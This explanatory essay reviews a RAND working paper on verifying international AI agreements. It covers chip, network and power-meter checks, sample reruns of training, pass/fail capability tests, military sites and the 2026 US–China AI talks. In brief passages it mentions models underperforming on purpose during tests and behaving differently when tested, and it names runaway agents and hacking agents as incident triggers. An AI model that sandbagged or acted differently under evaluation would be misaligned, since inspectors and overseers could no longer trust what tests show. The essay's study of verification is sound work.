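*Verifying International Agreements on AI: Six Layers of Verification* is a working paper by Mauricio Baker and four colleagues, most of them at the research organisation RAND. They reviewed earlier work and interviewed 18 experts, but the paper had not yet been formally peer reviewed. It covers projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months and excludes smaller ones, partly to make verification less intrusive.

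An agreement might say, for example, that a state must test each frontier model for the help it gives with weapons of mass destruction before deploying it widely. Whatever the rule, inspectors face much the same problem of finding out which models, data and code the state has used, so that someone can test them. The paper divides the problem into four subgoals:

1. Confirm that the state trained its declared models, and produced their outputs, in the way it claims.
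2. Confirm that the declared models, data and code have the required properties, such as a safe test score.
3. Confirm that known data centres have done no undeclared work.
4. Confirm that nobody has hidden data centres, or large scattered collections of chips, that could be used for violations.

A gap in one subgoal can make success in the others useless. For example, a perfect test of the declared model means little if a second, undeclared model was trained in the same building.

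The six layers are six ways of pursuing these subgoals.

| Layer | What it checks | What exists | What is missing or uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Records of what each chip has run | Some versions are common, because they also improve cybersecurity | Designs that both sides can vet, proof that a finished chip matches its design, adoption in leading chips |
| Network taps | Whether data passing between chips fits the declared work | Some versions could fit existing chips | Software to show that a cluster ran only the declared work |
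| Analog sensors, such as power meters | Whether the declared work adds up to the site's total, with a sample rerun on secured chips | Some versions could fit existing chips | Tests for forged records, good estimates of the power a job should use, tamper-proof enclosures |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation that an insider knows about | Precedents in other fields, little new technology needed | How many people are in on the secret, and how loyal they are |
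| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies between accounts | Precedents in other fields | How well staff can lie |
| National intelligence | Anything that human, cyber and signals sources reveal | Agencies already do this | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

The paper argues that each layer, fully built, could verify compliance alone, so six would provide plenty of redundancy. If each layer had a 50% chance of catching a violation and all six were independent, at least one would catch it 98% of the time (1 − 0.5^6). But the paper calls them only "largely independent", and some could easily fail together. A state that keeps its project small and its staff loyal weakens both whistleblowing and interviews, and a flaw in the clusters that both sides use for analysis could weaken both taps and sensors. If the three hardware layers always failed together, and so did the three personnel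 layers, the chance of catching a violation would be 75%. The true figure for layers of that quality lies between 75% and 98%.

A sensor in a declared building also cannot detect an undeclared building, so the fourth subgoal still depends on chip registers, searches and human sources.

The personnel layers could start soonest because they need relatively little preparation. According to the paper, the hardware layers will probably remain open to circumvention until researchers make substantial progress. It recommends funding, pilot schemes and teams that try to break the proposals. The paper outlines a plausible answer to every problem it identifies, but many of the devices do not exist yet, and more work is needed before two rival governments would trust them.

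Verification equipment could also leak trade secrets, or let whoever controls it switch off another country's chips. To limit the second danger, the paper proposes requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

### Checking one declared data centre

Suppose a state declares the data centre from the earlier worked example, with 100,000 H100 chips in 12,500 servers, and says it used the site for 145 days for one training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The numbers below are illustrative, and no two governments have carried out the whole procedure.

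**Declaring the chips.** The host gives inspectors a list of every chip, with its serial number and position. Opening all 12,500 servers would take too long, so the inspectors choose 300 at random. If 1% of the entries were false, the chance of finding at least one would be:

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

The inspectors also look for equipment missing from the list, since a host has more reason to leave chips out than to invent them. They seal the servers to make later changes visible.

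The host then declares which jobs the chips ran. 100,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed can do about 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP in 30 days. Inspectors add up the computation in the declared jobs and compare the total with an estimate based on the site's power meters to find any work the host has not explained.

The meters would have to be very accurate, because a 5% error over a year at this site comes to about 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP. That is slightly more than the earlier example needed to match the original model two years later, with efficiency tripling each year. Wasil and colleagues warn that coarse energy measurements may reveal only large violations. Inspectors also need to know how efficiently a job should run, because a host that understated its efficiency would have spare chip time for undeclared work. Network taps could help detect what the meters miss, since a large training run keeps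 its servers in constant communication.

**Recomputing a sample.** During training, developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights. Suppose the host saves 10,000 of them. For each one, it gives the inspectors a hash of the checkpoint and of the data and code that produced it. The hashes reveal nothing useful about the model, but they stop the host from secretly rewriting the record later.

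After the run, the inspectors pick 300 of the 10,000 segments at random. A separate cluster loads the checkpoint at the start of each segment, repeats the recorded work and compares the result with the next checkpoint. If 1% of the segments were false, the check would catch at least one about 95% of the time. If only 0.1% were false, the chance would be 26%.

Repeating 3% of the original run would occupy about 3,000 H100s for 145 days. A sample of 30 segments would need only 300 chips, but it would reliably expose fraud only if the fraud affected at least roughly a tenth of the record. Both governments would have to trust the cluster that repeats the work, so both would guard it, and neither could connect it to outside networks.

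A rerun rarely matches the original exactly, because chips round their results and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers. Inspectors therefore have to accept small differences. A host could try to hide something within that tolerance, or write code and data that reproduce correctly but misrepresent the purpose of the work. The RAND paper lists tests for such forgeries as an open research problem.

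**Running the agreed evaluation.** The inspectors now know, with some confidence, which model the training run produced. The host loads the model's weights into the shared cluster, which computes their hash and compares it with the final hash on record. The inspectors load a test the host has not seen, so the host could not have trained the model to pass it. Neither side can see what the other has loaded.

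Suppose the test has 100 cyberattack tasks and the agreement allows a model to solve at most 20. The cluster runs the test, displays "pass" or "fail", and erases everything else. The inspectors do not learn the score, the model's weights or how it solved any task, and the host does not learn the tasks.

Even a one-word answer can reveal more than intended if inspectors can repeat the test. By changing the limit each time, they could work out the exact score from seven yes-or-no answers, which are enough to distinguish 128 possibilities when there are only 101 scores. The agreement therefore has to fix the limit and the number of tests beforehand.

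Whether a model passes also depends on how thoroughly inspectors are allowed to test it, and the model might do badly on purpose, as Astra could when told to. Inspectors would need permission to give the model tools, allow it long runs and train a copy to stop refusing, all inside the cluster. Afterwards, they would need further checks that the model in use at the site had the same hash as the one they tested.

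A host's refusal of any step does not prove a violation, but the agreement could treat the refusal itself as one. The RAND paper notes that nuclear non-proliferation inspectors can assume the worst when a state will not cooperate.

### Information barriers

Nuclear inspectors worked on a similar problem decades ago. A state giving up a warhead wants to prove that a container holds one without revealing the weapon's design. But plutonium gives off gamma rays and neutrons, and a detailed measurement of them can reveal that design.

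An information barrier solves this by putting a detector and a simple computer in a sealed enclosure. The computer checks a few agreed properties and lights a green or red lamp. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed this method in the Trilateral Initiative. The properties they considered included whether plutonium was present, whether its mix of isotopes suited a weapon, and whether its mass exceeded an agreed minimum. They demonstrated the equipment, but the project ended without a working inspection agreement.

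Much of the difficulty was that neither side trusted the box. The host feared that it might store or transmit the measurement, and the inspectors feared that it might light the green lamp whatever it measured. One solution is to build ten identical boxes and let the inspectors choose one for the measurement and take the other nine apart. If the host had rigged one box, the inspectors would find it nine times out of ten. Governments could vet the power meters, network taps and test computers used in AI verification in the same way.

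The lamp on a nuclear information barrier confirms that a warhead is present, because the state wants credit for dismantling a real one. A test for a prohibited AI ability has to confirm that the ability is absent, which is harder because a model may fail only because the inspectors tried the wrong method. The model might also behave differently during a test, a problem that doesn't arise when inspectors measure plutonium isotopes.

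A warhead in a sealed container also stays the same, while a host can copy a model in minutes and retrain the copy after the inspectors leave. The AI test has to protect the inspectors' secrets as well as the host's, because the inspectors' tasks might reveal which software flaws their government knows about. It also needs a computer large enough to run a frontier model, which has many more places for a hidden flaw than a box with a detector and two lamps.

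AI is in some ways easier to verify than nuclear weapons. Inspectors can rerun part of a training run, which they can't do with plutonium production, and a hash identifies a model far more exactly than a seal identifies a warhead.

### Limits on compute and limits on capability

Because absence is so hard to prove, most proposals for AI agreements start with a limit on compute. Wasil and colleagues call FLOP thresholds relatively straightforward, though imperfect. The chips at a site limit how much compute it can use. A site with 1,000 H100s, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, can do at most about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, or twice that with 8-bit numbers, regardless of its staff's skill. Inspectors can establish this limit by counting chips, before the host has trained anything and without seeing any weights.

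Inspectors can run a capability test only once the model exists, by which time the host may already have used or copied it.

Governments care about what a model can do, not how much compute its training used. According to the RAND paper, even if inspectors could verify perfectly that a training run stayed below a compute limit, someone would still have to show that the limit addresses the danger. Such a limit catches large models that are harmless and misses small or adapted ones that are dangerous.

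A fixed compute limit also loosens over time. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, then after three years a limit of 10^26 FLOP would permit abilities that originally took 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP. To keep the permitted abilities constant, the parties would have to cut the limit to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Two thousand H100s could do that much computation in 54 days, so violations would by then be at the edge of what the RAND scheme covers. Each cut would also bring more universities and small companies under inspection.

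A sensible compromise is for governments to use compute to decide which projects inspectors visit, and a capability test to decide what each project may do next. This keeps the number of inspections manageable but leaves small projects unchecked, and more of them will matter each year.

### Military and intelligence sites

A government might accept all of these verification measures at a commercial data centre but refuse them at an air base. Negotiators could exempt military sites, cap them or inspect them under special rules.

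The argument for a military exemption is that governments may not sign an agreement without one. The EU's AI Act already has such an exemption. Standard IAEA agreements similarly let a state without nuclear weapons withdraw material from inspection for a non-explosive military use, such as fuel for submarines. An agreement that covered only civilian sites would slow most frontier development, because companies do most of it. But it would miss the secret projects and military versions of AI systems that it most needs to cover, and a state could move a prohibited civilian project to an exempt military site.

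A cap would limit how much compute a military site may hold, regardless of how that compute is used. Inspectors could count chips as they arrive and measure power at the fence, without entering the computer hall. This would be much less intrusive for an intelligence agency than an inspection inside the hall, and would still rule out the largest training runs.

A site capped at 10,000 H100s could do about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, which is above California's threshold for a frontier model. One capped at 1,000 could do 1% of the worked example's training compute in 145 days, which might be enough to adapt a strong commercial model. No cap could prevent such adaptation and still leave a military site useful. A state could also have several capped sites, so the agreement would need to limit the national total, and that limit would need to fall as chips and methods improved.

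Of the three options, only special inspections could reveal what a military model can do. Arms control offers precedents for inspections that protect secrets. Under the New START treaty of 2010, American and Russian inspectors visited each other's missile bases and counted warheads, which were covered to hide their shape. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a host shroud sensitive equipment during short-notice inspections, though these have never been used. For AI, the host could hide everything except the racks, keep the shared test cluster on its own base and release only a pass or fail result.

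An agency would have serious reasons to refuse an inspection. The sensors might be spying devices, and even a "fail" result would reveal to a rival that the agency has a powerful weapon. Inspectors would also have reasons for doubt, because the host would control which rooms they entered and might need weeks to prepare a visit. They could test the model the host presented, but an agency that had adapted a second copy elsewhere would pass.

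A cap is probably the most realistic first step, since both sides could check it without access to the other's secrets. It would give some confidence that a military site had not trained a new frontier model from scratch, but almost none about adapted models. Confidence about those would have to come from inspections or human sources.

### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China, the two governments that would matter most to such an agreement, agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to start new talks on AI safety. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) cites former US officials who said the talks could give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, which also gives Chinese officials a reason to be careful in them.

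The US and China held their first exchange on AI in September as part of a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), which quotes China's commerce ministry. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed on an emergency hotline and hoped to discuss protocols for dangers such as runaway agents and attacks by non-state groups, according to the Hong Kong newspaper 信報's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*.

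Later that month Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping endorsed the plan in Washington. The White House announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reports that the channel had no starting date and that the two governments had not settled which incidents would trigger it or what information each would share. In mid-November it was still unclear who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

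In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that for a channel to work, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other, and probably employ technical staff for the job. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent that broke into computers in either country. The White House's October demand for immediate incident reports partly meets the first condition on the American side.

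Such a channel could help prevent a panic after an accident like the attack on Hugging Face. It would do little to reveal a hidden crossing, because a crossing might not cause an incident, and the government that owned the model would decide whether to send an alert.

#### Whether the November exchange took place

Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next round of the dialogue was apparently due on 27 November. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, says both sides had confirmed that date, but no second outlet supports it, and there is no public confirmation that the officials met. The Shenzhen summit could loosely count as the promised exchange, though talks between presidents are a poor substitute for a meeting of experts in model testing.

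The summit's main result on AI was an understanding about military use. Bessent said both leaders agreed that no major military operation should start unless a human is involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese account was more general. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported that Xi called for the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's Czech analysis *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The analysis also cites a 2024 agreement between President Biden and Xi that humans must keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

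Back in Washington, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. He did not say what they would contain or when they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). When an NBC interviewer asked what the minimum safeguards would be, he said the two leaders had not gone into definitions, as Realitatea's *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi* reports.

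#### Whether anyone discussed verification

No public statement from the US or Chinese government mentions verification. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance with this understanding. The promise would be unusually hard to check because it does not specify whether a commander must approve each strike or only the whole operation, and because either side could change its software an hour after an inspection.

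Testing is the item on the published agenda closest to verification. Before the summit, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri proposed that the talks next address what developers must do before they release a system. Sharing methods would not let either side check the other's models, but the two governments must agree on a test before they can agree on what counts as passing it.

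According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought September's modest results might be close to the most the relationship could support. The United States tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips on 16 November, three days before the leaders met. Bessent also said that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy because it was building its own supply. If that supply grows, a register of Western-made chips would cover a smaller share of China's chips, and any verification scheme would depend more on Chinese manufacturers opening their records. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
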